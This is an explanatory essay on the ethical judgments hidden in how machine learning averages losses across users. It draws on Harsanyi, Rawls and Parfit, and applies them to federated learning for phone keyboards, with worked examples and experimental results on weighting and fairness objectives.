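# Hidden welfare judgments in how losses are averaged across people

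## Losses, weights and welfare functions

Machine learning means fitting a computer program, the model, to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. A keyboard app's model learns to guess the next word from sentences that people have typed, and a medical model learns to read X-rays from images that doctors have labelled. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on one example. It can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or it can depend on the probability the model gave to the word the person actually typed. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss over the collected examples as small as possible, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization.

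The examples often come from different people, so the average loss combines one person's bad results with another's. A developer who chooses the model with the lower average is deciding whose errors matter and how much, usually without meaning to. Economists make this choice explicitly with a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's well-being into one number and ranks outcomes by it. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that anyone who optimizes a plain average, such as accuracy, also takes a position on how value should be distributed.

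That position combines weights, which set how much each person's outcome counts in the total, with curvature, which sets how much extra concern goes to people because they fare worse. Most of the confusion in this area comes from treating the two as one. A developer can weight everyone equally and give no extra concern to the badly served, or give them a great deal of extra concern while weighting heavy users more.

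### Ana, Ben and four models

Suppose Ana and Ben use the same system. Over a month, Ana sends it 90 queries and Ben sends 10. The developers can choose among four models, each of which serves Ana and Ben differently.

| Model | Ana's mean loss | Ben's mean loss | Per-example average | Per-user average | Mean of squared losses | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.05 | 0.60 | **0.105** | 0.325 | 0.181 | 0.60 |
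| N | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.128 | **0.240** | 0.077 | 0.38 |
| P | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.250 | **0.065** | 0.30 |
| R | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.078 | **0.28** |

The per-example average counts every query once, so Ana gets 90 percent of the weight and M comes out best. The per-user average takes each person's mean and then averages the two means. This raises Ben's weight from 10 percent to 50 percent, and N comes out best, although the curvature is the same in both columns.

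The next column weights the two people equally but squares each one's mean loss before averaging. Squaring makes a given improvement count for more when it goes to the person with the larger loss. Near model M, where Ben's loss is twelve times Ana's, a tiny reduction for Ben counts twelve times as much as the same reduction for Ana; near P it counts only one and a half times as much. P has the lowest score in this column. The last column uses only the larger of the two losses. R scores lowest there, although moving from P to R raises Ana's loss by 0.08 and lowers Ben's by only 0.02.

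So four defensible-sounding summaries of the same eight numbers lead to four different products. Working backwards from the product to the judgment is hard, because different judgments can lead to the same product. P also has the lowest weighted average without squaring if Ben's weight is between about 56 and 80 percent. N has the lowest average loss when each user counts equally, but it also wins if the developers keep the 90–10 weights and square the losses. Someone who sees only that a company shipped N can't tell whether the company counts its users equally or gives extra weight to the heavy user and to bad outcomes.

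### The formulas

Person i has well-being uᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. This notation keeps the formulas for the main welfare functions short.

- Weighted sum: W = Σ wᵢuᵢ. With equal weights this is the utilitarian rule.
- Prioritarian sum: W = Σ wᵢg(uᵢ), where g always rises but rises more and more slowly.
- Nash welfare: W = Π uᵢ^wᵢ, the product of everyone's well-being, each term raised to its weight. With equal weights it is the geometric mean.
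- Maximin: W = min uᵢ, the well-being of the worst-off person.

The weighted power mean, (Σ wᵢuᵢᵖ)^(1/p), covers all of these cases or close relatives of them. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) use this family of functions in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*. It is the weighted sum at p = 1, and becomes Nash welfare as p falls toward 0 and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. In their example, one policy gives two people well-being of 3 and 0, and another gives each of them 1. A utilitarian prefers the first policy because its total is 3 rather than 2, while someone who ranks by the minimum prefers the second because its minimum is 1 rather than 0.

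The main attraction of the formula here is that the weights and the exponent p can be set separately. The exception is when p reaches minus infinity. The weights then have no effect, so it no longer matters whether Ana has 90 percent of the weight or 10. The weighting problem returns in another form, because someone still has to decide which people or groups to compare separately.

Losses are minimized, not maximized, so the exponent runs in the opposite direction. In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins (2023) calls an aggregate of harms "malfare". Its exponent p starts at 1 and goes up, and a higher p means more concern for the badly served. Cousins places prioritarian views between the utilitarian and worst-case ends of this scale. With equal weights on Ana and Ben, N has the lowest power mean up to a p of roughly 1.3, P has the lowest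 from there until somewhere between 9 and 10, and R has the lowest beyond that. The squared-loss column corresponds to p = 2.

Nash welfare is harder to apply to losses because it needs a positive quantity that people want more of. If 1 minus the loss serves as a proxy for well-being, the products for M, N, P and R are 0.380, 0.558, 0.560 and 0.518, so P ranks first, just ahead of N. The choice of proxy matters, as shown later.

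### Harsanyi's argument for a plain sum

The most famous argument for no curvature at all is mathematical. It uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function as its measure of well-being, which an observer can build from a person's choices among gambles. If Ana is indifferent between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, then B is halfway between A and C on her scale.

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from three premises. First, every individual's preferences over risky prospects obey the standard axioms of rational choice, so each individual has a scale of this kind. Second, the preferences of society, or of a moral observer ranking on its behalf, obey the same axioms. Third, if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is too. Together, these premises imply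 that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ, plus a constant.

Suppose one prospect uses a coin flip to decide whether Ana gets utility 1 and Ben 0, or the reverse, while another gives both ½ for certain. Each of them expects ½ either way, so each is indifferent, and the third premise makes society indifferent as well. But anyone who applies a flattening function g to each person's final utility and then takes the expected total will strictly prefer the second prospect, because two people at ½ score higher than one at 1 and one at 0. Only a straight-line g avoids this conflict, so a prioritarian has to give up one of the premises. Much of *Another Defence of the Priority View* (Parfit 2012) discusses what prioritarians should say when the effects of an act are uncertain.

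The theorem does not determine the weights. As stated, with a third premise that covers only indifference, it does not even make them positive. Positive weights require a stronger premise, that society prefers a prospect if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Even then, as the essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes, everyone gets a vote but some people's votes may count for more than others'. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi's result to justify aiming language models at the population's average utility, but an average weights everyone equally, which the theorem does not require.

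Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, sets out a separate argument for equal weights as a thought experiment. A person compares two social systems without knowing what position he or she would hold in either, and assumes a probability of 1/n of taking the place of each of the n members. A rational chooser maximizes expected utility, which under those odds is the average utility of the members.

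Empirical risk minimization has the same form as Harsanyi's lottery, an expectation under a random draw, but it draws examples rather than people. That draw has a nine in ten chance of picking one of Ana's queries, while Harsanyi's lottery gives Ana and Ben equal chances. Harsanyi's lottery supports the per-user average only if each person's well-being follows their mean loss. If well-being follows total loss, which accumulates over Ana's 90 queries, the same lottery gives the per-example ranking.

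Critics have also long questioned the measure itself. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilities built from gambles express people's attitudes to risk, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that someone who pays $5 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 must, on this theory, attach at least a thousand times as much utility to the $1,000 as to the $5, so the purchase is evidence of how much the money matters to the buyer. That may be right, but someone who valued money as most people do and happened to like risk could make the same purchase. The economist Amartya Sen later made a similar objection, that the theorem gives a sum of numbers that represent choices, and it takes a further argument to show that those numbers measure well-being.

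### Rawls and the worst off

Rawls drew the opposite conclusion from a very similar thought experiment. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), he imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even their own idea of a good life. He thinks they would reject the utilitarian rule. Each wants to protect their own interests, so no one has a reason to accept a lasting loss merely because it raises the total for everybody else.

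Rawls argues that people who did not know their own place in society would choose equal basic liberties first. They would then allow social and economic inequalities only if these are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged". The second condition is called the difference principle. If two arrangements were equally good for the worst-off group, they would choose the one that is better for the second worst-off group, and so on up.

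Rawls's difference principle looks like maximin when written as a formula, and Harsanyi and most later writers call it that. Rawls deliberately avoided the name. He used "maximin" for a rule for one person choosing under great uncertainty, while the difference principle is a rule of justice for the basic structure of a society, its constitution and main economic institutions. The principle compares representative members of social positions by an index of "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls also denied that the argument for it depended on people being extremely averse to risk.

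Harsanyi thought the maximin principle led to absurd results. In one example, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so a strict follower of maximin must take the New York job however small the chance of a crash. By the same reasoning, they must never cross a street. Harsanyi argued that such a person behaves as if the worst case were practically certain. In his moral example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one who is otherwise healthy and one with terminal cancer who would gain a few months. On Harsanyi's reading, the difference principle requires the doctor to treat the cancer patient.

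The same complaint can be stated in losses. If P is replaced with an imaginary model that gives Ana a loss of 0.01 and Ben 0.29, R is still better on a worst-case ranking because it gives each of them 0.28. Ana's loss must therefore rise by 0.27 to lower Ben's by 0.01. Cousins turns this into a defining property of the worst-case rule: a small enough transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one is an improvement no matter how much of it is lost along the way.

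Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi asked what number of people could mark the boundary between two kinds of morality. His objection to a boundary based on size alone seems right, because the antibiotic case can be scaled up to a national policy on whether scarce medical staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the sickest. But Rawls also restricted who counts as least advantaged. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains, he later specified that the least advantaged are fully cooperating members of society, the lowest income class rather than the gravely ill. The principle then no longer covers the cancer patient, so it gives the doctor no answer.

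Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the conflict between Rawls and Harsanyi to different moral ideals, which makes it more than a disagreement about probability. Rawls's set-up is meant to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal odds model an impersonal concern for the total. If that is right, decision theory cannot settle whether a developer should minimize the average loss or the worst one. The label "Rawlsian" would also require more than taking a maximum over groups, because a group's error rate on an image task is not an index of primary goods, and an image classifier is rarely part of the basic structure of a society.

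Harsanyi did accept that maximin can serve as a practical approximation, for instance in studies of taxation, because it requires less detailed information about how one person's gains compare with another's.

### Parfit's priority view

The philosopher Derek Parfit named a view that lies between the plain sum and absolute priority for the worst off. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995), a lecture from 1991, defines it: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." A large enough gain to someone better off can still outweigh a small gain to someone worse off, so the view avoids Harsanyi's objection that absolute priority would justify any loss to others, however large, to help the worst off. The lecture starts with Thomas Nagel's example of a parent who has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the city would help the second child, but moving to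 the suburbs would help the healthy child substantially more. A utilitarian would choose the suburbs because only the size of the benefit counts, while a prioritarian also considers who receives it and may choose the city.

Parfit's main purpose was to separate prioritarianism from a belief in equality. An egalitarian, in Parfit's sense, thinks it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. A prioritarian thinks that people's absolute levels matter and that the gap between them has no importance of its own. Parfit compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down.

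Egalitarian and priority views disagree when somebody loses and nobody gains. Suppose model P has losses of 0.20 for Ana and 0.30 for someone else, and Ana's loss then rises to 0.30. An egalitarian has to say that this change is better in at least one respect, because the gap has closed. Parfit calls this the levelling down objection. On the priority view, the change is not better in any respect, and squared loss rises accordingly. The worst loss stays at 0.30, so plain maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, and only Rawls's tie-breaking version ranks the original P higher. A training penalty on the gap between groups, by contrast, would reward the change. Prioritarian and maximin objectives therefore should not be called egalitarian, though people often describe them that way.

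Parfit concedes that the priority view does not determine how much priority to give to the worse off, which is a matter of judgment. Developers therefore won't find the exponent for their loss function in a philosophical text, and the 2 in squared loss is chosen for convenience unless someone argues for it.

Parfit distinguishes two reasons for giving more weight to a poor person's dollar. Economists have long observed that an extra dollar benefits a poor person more than a rich one, and a utilitarian can favour the poor on that ground alone. The priority view adds that even equal benefits matter morally more when they go to someone worse off, which Parfit describes as utility having diminishing moral importance. Both reasons lead to a curve with the same formula, so the formula alone doesn't show whether a weighting is utilitarian or prioritarian.

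Minimizing average squared loss can be either prioritarian or utilitarian. If well-being falls in proportion to loss, squaring expresses extra moral concern for the people served badly, and the objective is prioritarian. But harm may grow with the square of the loss, so that a keyboard that misses twice as often is four times as annoying. Then the squared loss already measures the harm, and a utilitarian who adds up harms will minimize it with no special concern for anyone. The formula is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a claim about how loss affects people's well-being.

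Parfit also asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off at the moment or over their whole lives. He notes that the two can differ; for example, a rich person may be suffering from a painful illness. The difference is even greater with losses, because the person with the largest loss is the one whom this particular system serves worst. Ben's autocomplete may work badly for him even though his life is comfortable.

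### What each rule needs to compare

Adding or ranking people's well-being requires comparing one person's with another's. Economists call the assumption that this is possible interpersonal comparability, and it comes in two kinds. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, introduces the first with the example of a spare concert ticket. Deciding which friend would enjoy the concert most means comparing differences, the gain each friend would get from going. The second kind compares levels, for example to decide which friend is worst off. Adding up utilities requires only comparable differences, because raising one person's whole scale by a constant doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. Maximin requires comparable levels, because it starts by identifying the worst-off person.

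The example of Ana and Ben illustrates both points. Suppose that a unit of loss hurts Ben twice as much as it hurts Ana. The sum of harms is then 1.25 for M, 0.86 for N, 0.80 for P and 0.84 for R. The equal-weight choice moves from N to P, so a utilitarian who wrongly assumed equal units would choose the wrong model. Suppose instead that the units are equal, but Ana has a fixed hardship worth 0.15 of loss whichever model she gets. Every sum rises by 0.15, so N still has the lowest. But Ana is now the worse off under P, at 0.35, and under R, at 0.43. P therefore replaces R as the maximin choice, which a follower of maximin would miss by ignoring her hardship.

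Prioritarianism requires comparing both gains and levels of well-being across people, since the importance of a gain depends on its size and on how well off the recipient is. Nash welfare multiplies people's well-being together, so doubling one person's well-being in every outcome doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. It therefore does not require comparable units, but it does require a meaningful zero for each person.

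Opinions differ on whether anyone can make these comparisons. Harsanyi argues that people make them constantly, as parents and voters, and that they have a definite meaning. To compare Ben's utility with her own, Ana must estimate what utility she would have with Ben's circumstances, upbringing and tastes, given that the same psychological laws govern them both. Her estimate may be wrong, but a judgment that can be wrong still has meaning. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends making such comparisons and proposes using the smallest increment of happiness a person can perceive as the unit. Rawls had criticized this kind of unit, and Harsanyi agreed that using it in ethics requires some arbitrary moral assumptions.

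Rawls preferred to rely on less information. Once the worst-off position is identified, the difference principle requires only that person's ranking of the alternatives, not exact amounts or sums. The index of primary goods gives people something they can observe and agree on.

Machine learning does something similar when it averages losses across people. Loss is public, exact and measured in the same unit for everyone, but that unit measures prediction error, so 0.1 of loss may not mean the same to Ana as to Ben.

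### Loss is not well-being

Rosenfeld and Xu list what a developer must assume to read accuracy as social welfare. Users must get their utility from correct predictions. They must all have the same utility function, so that a correct prediction is worth the same to each of them. The prediction itself must be the outcome, with no further decision in between, and the weights must be uniform. Their example of a school that trains a model to choose students for extra tutoring shows how easily this reading fails. The model predicts whether the tutoring will work, but its accuracy doesn't measure how much each student would gain from passing the exam.

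Their list also treats each data point as one individual. In Ana and Ben's system a data point is a query, and weighting queries equally gives people very unequal weights.

Log loss, the most common loss in modern machine learning, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It is minus the logarithm of the probability q that the model assigned to the right answer. Its average over n examples is −(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ, which equals minus the logarithm of (q₁q₂…qₙ)^(1/n), the geometric mean of the probabilities. So minimizing average log loss also maximizes the geometric mean of the probabilities.

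Suppose one model gives probability 0.9 to the word Ana wants and 0.1 to the word Ben wants, and another gives 0.4 to each. The first has the higher average probability (0.5 against 0.4), but the second has the lower average log loss (0.92 against 1.20) and the higher geometric mean probability (0.4 against 0.3). Training on log loss therefore favours the second model. This is a utilitarian choice if well-being is the log probability. If well-being is the probability itself, it is a Nash choice, and a utilitarian would choose the first model. The training objective is the same in both cases, so calling it "utilitarian" or "Nash" adds a claim about what users care about that is not in the training code.

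The table of four models has the same ambiguity. Nash welfare was highest for P when well-being was measured as 1 minus the loss. If the numbers in the table are mean log losses and well-being is instead measured as the typical (geometric mean) probability, Nash welfare is highest for N. Neither measure of well-being is especially plausible. A person typing on a phone benefits when the right word appears among the few suggestions on the screen, and a rise in its probability from 0.3 to 0.4 may change nothing the person can see.

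The ordinary per-example average is utilitarian when each example carries equal stakes, so that an extra 0.1 of loss on any query does the same harm, whoever sent the query and however that person's other queries went. Total harm must also be the sum of these harms, the data must contain queries in proportion to real use, and the same people must keep using the system whichever model the developers choose. Under those conditions, total harm is proportional to total loss. Ana then counts for more than Ben in the average only because she has nine times as many occasions to be harmed, which a utilitarian should accept.

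Model M is then the better choice, with a total loss of 10.5 against 12.8 for N. But different assumptions about use can reverse this result. If one of Ben's queries matters a little more than twice as much as one of Ana's, perhaps because he is writing to his doctor while she is chatting, N causes less total harm. N is also better if what matters is each person's overall experience of the system and 10 queries shape that experience as much as 90 do, because the per-user average is then the utilitarian one. The same utilitarian principle can therefore support equal weight for every example or equal weight for every person, depending on the facts about use.

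When we use total loss instead of mean loss, Ana's loss is 4.5 and Ben's is 6.0 under M, while Ana's is 25.2 and Ben's is 2.8 under R. M now has the smallest sum, the smallest sum of squares and the smallest worst case, so the utilitarian, the prioritarian and the follower of maximin all choose the model that serves Ben worst. That may be fine for the utilitarian, who needs only the differences between models. The other two need to know how well off each person is, and total loss is a poor measure of that because it ranks someone who never uses the system as the best off.

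## Phone keyboards: averaging over examples or over users

A phone keyboard learns to suggest the next word from what people have typed, and some people type far more than others. Because the text is private, keyboard makers have good reason not to copy it all to a central computer. In federated learning, many phones train one shared model together while the text stays on the phones. Google has trained next-word models for its keyboard this way. A server combines the results from the phones, and its software must set how much each phone counts when one holds thousands of sentences and another holds a dozen.

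### Federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging, repeats four steps. This is how Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, set it out:

1. The server draws a small group of phones at random. Phone k has probability pₖ on each draw.
2. The server sends these phones the current model.
3. Each phone trains its copy on its own text, going through the text a fixed number of times.
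4. The phones send back their changed copies, and the server averages them into the next shared model.

The pₖ are welfare weights. The usual choice is nₖ/n, where nₖ is the number of examples on phone k and n is the total on all phones. Training then aims to minimize Σ (nₖ/n)Fₖ, where Fₖ is the mean loss on phone k. Since nₖFₖ is the total loss on phone k, this sum is the total loss on all phones divided by n. That is the per-example average, the same objective as if all the text had been on one computer. Ana, who has 90 sentences to Ben's 10, gets 90 percent of the weight.

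If each person has one phone, setting pₖ = 1/m for m phones makes the objective the per-user average. Each of Ben's ten sentences then counts nine times as much as one of Ana's. *Federated Automatic Differentiation* (Rush, Charles and Garrett, 2024) lists these as the two common weighting schemes and describes a version that applies the weights when the server averages the results.

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) pointed out in *Agnostic Federated Learning* that researchers had studied most aspects of federated learning but not whether the per-example average was the right target. For instance, phones take part only when they have a connection or are charging, so nₖ partly reflects who has a charger and good Wi-Fi. The paper describes a hypothetical training set that comes mostly from expensive phones, 70 percent of them owned by engineers and other technical people, while most phones in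 use belong to everyone else.

### How engineering sets the weights

A team that counts each phone once may still not get a per-user average. Suppose each phone goes through its text once in batches of ten sentences, so Ana's phone takes nine training steps and Ben's takes one. When the steps are small, the total change to each phone's copy of the model is roughly its number of steps times the direction that would help its owner most. A plain average of the two changes therefore gives Ana nine times Ben's influence, as a per-example average would. If the lottery also favours phones in proportion to their text, the ratio is about 81 to 1. Li and colleagues' experiments combined such a lottery with one full pass per device, so devices with more data probably had more influence than nₖ/n suggests.

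Having every phone take the same number of steps would make their influence roughly equal again. When phones take many steps, their copies of the model drift apart, and Rush and colleagues note that many federated methods are then not equivalent to gradient descent on any loss function. In that case, there is no exact welfare function to recover from the code.

Privacy requirements favour equal weights. Even if the text stays on the phone, the changes the phone sends back can reveal something about what its owner typed. Many systems therefore add differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that leaving out any one person would barely change the probability of ending up with any particular model. *pfl-research* (Granqvist, Song and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Apple's software for simulating federated learning, describes the common method, in which the system shrinks any change that exceeds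 a set size and then adds random noise to the total. There must be enough noise to hide the most influential person, so one heavily weighted user makes the result noisier for everybody. Rush and colleagues explain that certain privacy mechanisms need uniform weights for this reason. A keyboard team can therefore switch from counting examples to counting users to meet a privacy requirement, without anyone having discussed whose typing matters.

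When the model serves someone badly, their phone tends to send back a larger change, since there is more to correct. So the size limit often shrinks the changes that a prioritarian would want to enlarge.

Privacy also makes some welfare functions easier to use than others. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the phones' messages. A prioritarian sum fits this method well, because each phone can raise its own loss to a power before sending anything. Finding the worst-served or median phone is harder.

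Caps on data per user are another hidden weight. In Granqvist and colleagues' benchmark on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, each user contributes at most 64 sentences. Such a cap would cut Ana's share of a per-example average from 90 to about 86 percent. For Aya, a dataset of prompts and answers by human annotators, the limit is also 64, but the researchers split the data of anyone above it into several artificial users. If every user then counted once, Ana would count twice. The same limit takes influence away from heavy contributors in one benchmark and can give them extra votes in the other. (Developers of chat models have capped prompts per user too.)

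Rush and colleagues use their method to learn the client weights during training. That may well give a model that scores better, but somebody still has to choose the measure used to score it, which is itself some average over phones.

### Scoring the model

Developers face the same choice when they test the finished model. Granqvist and colleagues give an example with two users, one with a single data point that the model gets right and one with seven that it gets wrong. The average of the two users' accuracies is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, while the accuracy over all eight data points is 1/8 = 0.125. They recommend the per-user figure for personalized models, and the overall figure for researchers who care about the shared model's performance on the entire dataset, because the overall figure shows that the model fails on most data points.

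Suppose one user contributes seven examples and another contributes one, and the model gets the seven right and the one wrong. The overall accuracy is 0.875, but the per-user accuracy is 0.5. The overall figure doesn't show that the model failed completely for the second user. Apple's software can compute both averages, but the benchmark results published with it in 2024 use test data that isn't divided by user.

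The gap can be large on real data. One of Li and colleagues' datasets treats each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays as a device, and the model predicts the next character of text. Some roles are far longer than others. The standard model was right 51.1 percent of the time when every prediction counted equally, and 61.4 percent when every role counted equally. Their proposed alternative raised the first figure to 52.1 and lowered the second to 60.0. The second change is within the variation between runs, but anyone who took both changes at face value would choose a different model depending on which average they used.

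The WILDS benchmark, a 2021 collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, uses another summary for its Amazon product reviews. It computes the model's accuracy for each reviewer and reports the tenth percentile, so the model is more accurate for about 90 percent of reviewers. This measure counts people equally and emphasizes the badly served, but it is neither maximin nor prioritarian. The score could stay the same even if a model improved for the very worst-served reviewers or for everyone in the top half.

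Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, makes a more general complaint about how search engines and recommender systems are evaluated. Researchers score how useful the results were for each query or user and then average the scores. Diaz calls average utilitarianism "an implicit value present in almost every information access experiment", and contrasts it with librarians' codes of ethics, which often include equal access. Diaz proposes using leximin as well as the average. Leximin is maximin with Rawls's rule that ties are broken by the second-worst score, then the third-worst, and so on. The tie-breaking is essential in practice. On one 2021 search task, 83 percent of the entries had the same worst score as another entry.

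The rankings changed a lot when Diaz re-scored the search competitions. One system fell from 6th place to 36th, and another rose from 31st to 9th.

Diaz is right that taking an average is a moral choice. But it is a utilitarian one only if the score measures benefit in the same unit for everybody, and a search metric may not. The proposed alternative also may not help the worst-served person, because the worst-off "individual" in the search tests is a query, and the same person may have sent both the worst query and the best one.

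Diaz also shows that leximin and the average agree when every score is either 0 or 1. If a keyboard is scored one word at a time, with each suggestion either right or wrong, a utilitarian and a follower of leximin will both count the right suggestions. Extra concern for badly served users makes no difference until someone groups the words by person and works out how well the keyboard does for each.

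### Raising each phone's loss to a power

Li and colleagues build this extra concern into training. Their method, q-fair federated learning, first takes the mean loss Fₖ on each device and then minimizes

Σ pₖFₖ^(q+1) / (q+1).

The derivative of x^(q+1)/(q+1) is x^q, so a small change in the model changes this sum by Σ pₖFₖ^q × (the change in Fₖ). Each device therefore pulls on the model with strength pₖFₖ^q, where pₖ is its weight and Fₖ^q is the priority it gets for being badly served. At q = 0, Fₖ^q is always 1, which gives the ordinary objective. At q = 1, the method minimizes the weighted sum of squared losses. Near model M from the earlier table, Ben's loss is twelve times Ana's, but Ana has nine times his weight, so his pull is 12/9, or 1.33, times hers. At q = 2, it is 144/9, or 16, times hers.

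The exponent on Cousins's malfare scale is q + 1. The objective is prioritarian if well-being falls in proportion to loss. The idea comes from α-fairness, a formula engineers use to share capacity in wireless networks. The formula gives the total at α = 0, Nash welfare at α = 1 and maximin as α goes to infinity.

As q grows, the largest loss dominates the sum. The limit is the objective that Mohri and colleagues had proposed under the name agnostic federated learning:

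minimize, over models, the maximum over λ of Σ λₖFₖ.

The λₖ are weights that add up to 1. A hypothetical opponent sees the model first, then picks the weights that maximize the weighted sum of losses. Because the sum is linear in the weights, the opponent can do no better than to put all the weight on the device with the largest loss. Restricting the opponent to a narrower range of weights makes the rule less extreme.

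Mohri and colleagues argue for this mainly on the grounds that developers don't know what mix of people will use the model, so they should prepare for the worst mix. A utilitarian who was very unsure about the future users might accept this reason for caution. Mohri and colleagues also present the rule as a form of fairness, which needs a separate argument.

### What happened to the worst-served devices

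Li and colleagues tried three rules on four datasets. None of the datasets comes from a keyboard, and the models were small, so these historical results are not a guide to a current product. Synthetic consists of 100 artificial devices. Vehicle has 23 sensors, and the model tells two types of vehicle apart. Sent140 has 1,101 Twitter accounts, and the model judges whether a tweet is positive or negative. The fourth is the Shakespeare data. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for the worst-served tenth of devices, with the average over all test examples in brackets.

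| Data | Examples count equally | Devices count equally | q-fair | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 18.8 (80.8) | 30.0 (82.2) | 31.1 (79.0) | 1 |
| Vehicle | 43.0 (87.3) | 45.4 (86.8) | 69.9 (87.7) | 5 |
| Sent140 | 15.9 (65.1) | 21.1 (66.6) | 23.0 (66.5) | 1 |
| Shakespeare | 39.7 (51.1) | 41.0 (50.9) | 42.1 (52.1) | 0.001 |

The most impressive result is on Vehicle. The worst tenth of its 23 sensors, which is only two or three sensors, gained 27 points, while the average did not fall and the best tenth lost less than two points. Vehicle is also the cleanest test of curvature, because its sensors hold similar amounts of data, about 1,900 examples each. Counting devices equally therefore barely changed the weights or the outcome, and nearly all of the gain came with the exponent.

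The other rows are harder to interpret because each accuracy is based on only about five tweets. An account in Sent140 has about 53 tweets on average, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing. If the model were right 65 percent of the time for every account, chance alone would put the worst tenth of accounts at about 28 percent and the best tenth at 100 percent. Much of the apparent inequality between accounts is therefore probably due to chance. Any per-user score has this problem, and it is worst for users with the least data.

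On the Shakespeare data, q was 0.001, which gives a role with twice the loss of another only 0.07 percent more weight. The exponent can therefore hardly explain why the worst-served roles did better. The improvement may be noise, or it may come from the training method, whose step sizes also depend on q.

Li and colleagues tried nine values of q and kept the one that most reduced the variance of accuracy while the average stayed within 1 percent of its old value. The near-constant averages in the table are therefore partly a result of the selection. This rule also put the average ahead of concern for badly served users, because it excluded any q that moved the average further, however much it helped them.

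Variance is also an odd measure for a prioritarian objective, because it reflects only the gaps between devices. On the Synthetic data, raising q from 2 to 5 lowered average accuracy from 74.7 to 67.2 percent. Accuracy fell from 99.9 to 94.3 percent for the best tenth of devices and from 32.2 to 30.0 percent for the worst tenth. Yet the result counts as fairer by variance, which fell from 410 to 369. This is an experimental example of Parfit's levelling down objection, although the drop for the worst tenth is within the variation between runs.

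Li and colleagues suggest that equal weights for devices did worse than the q-fair rule on test data because of overfitting. Equal weights stay fixed throughout training, so a device with very few examples keeps a strong influence even after the model has fitted them, and the model ends up memorizing those examples. Under the q-fair rule, a device's influence shrinks as its loss falls. The Shakespeare results fit this explanation. On the training text, accuracy for the worst tenth of devices was 54.1 percent with equal weights and 48.0 percent with the q-fair rule. On new text, equal weights did worse, with 41.0 percent against 42.1 percent.

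On Vehicle, every sensor has plenty of data and equal weights did badly in training too (46.6 percent against 71.3), so overfitting doesn't explain their poor result. On the other three datasets, the q-fair rule's lead for the worst tenth is only one or two points, about as large as the variation between runs. On Synthetic, many people would prefer equal weights, which scored one point lower for the worst tenth but three points higher on average.

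#### Doctorates and documents

Both research groups also used Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They split it into people with and without a doctorate. In Li and colleagues' runs, standard training produced correct predictions for 69.9 percent of people with doctorates, the worse-served group, and 83.2 percent of people overall. The q-fair rule with q = 2 raised accuracy for people with doctorates to 74.4 percent and lowered overall accuracy to 82.3 percent.

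Only 413 of the 32,561 people in the training data have doctorates, so even a small loss of accuracy for everyone else adds more errors than the new model removes. In a population of 10,000 with the same proportions, it would be right about 6 more people with doctorates and wrong about 89 more of the others. The "worst-off" group here is also one of the best-educated groups in the country, which shows that a group can be hard for a model to classify without being badly off.

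It isn't clear that the exponent produced this gain either. With q = 0.01, where curvature is again negligible, accuracy for the doctorate group was already 74.1 percent. In the q-fair method, a group's size affects only its chance of being selected for a round. Both groups took part in every round of this test, so they probably ended up with equal weights.

Mohri and colleagues ran another test with keyboards in mind, since people use the same keyboard for chat and email. They mixed about 300,000 short sentences of film dialogue with about 50,000 longer sentences from documents, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. A perplexity of 80 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 80 equally likely words.

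| Training | Documents | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0 | 62.5 |
| Agnostic | 86.3 | 78.5 |
| On that kind of text only | 84.0 | 61.0 |

Agnostic training improved the worse figure, the one for documents, as intended, but made dialogue 26 percent worse. Documents are harder to predict even for a model trained only on them. Compared with the specialist models in the last row, standard training was 15 percent worse on documents and 2 percent worse on dialogue, while agnostic training was 3 percent worse on documents and 29 percent worse on dialogue. Maximin needs comparable levels, and the result here depends on which level the developers compare. Minimizing the largest shortfall from what is achievable favors standard training, while minimizing the highest raw loss favors agnostic training.

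Letting people use different models removes some of the conflict. Li and colleagues trained several models with different values of q and let each device keep the one that worked best on its own validation data. On Vehicle this gave an average of 88.5 percent, with 70.0 for the worst tenth and 95.8 for the best, which is at least as good as either single model on all three measures. This approach required more computation and communication.

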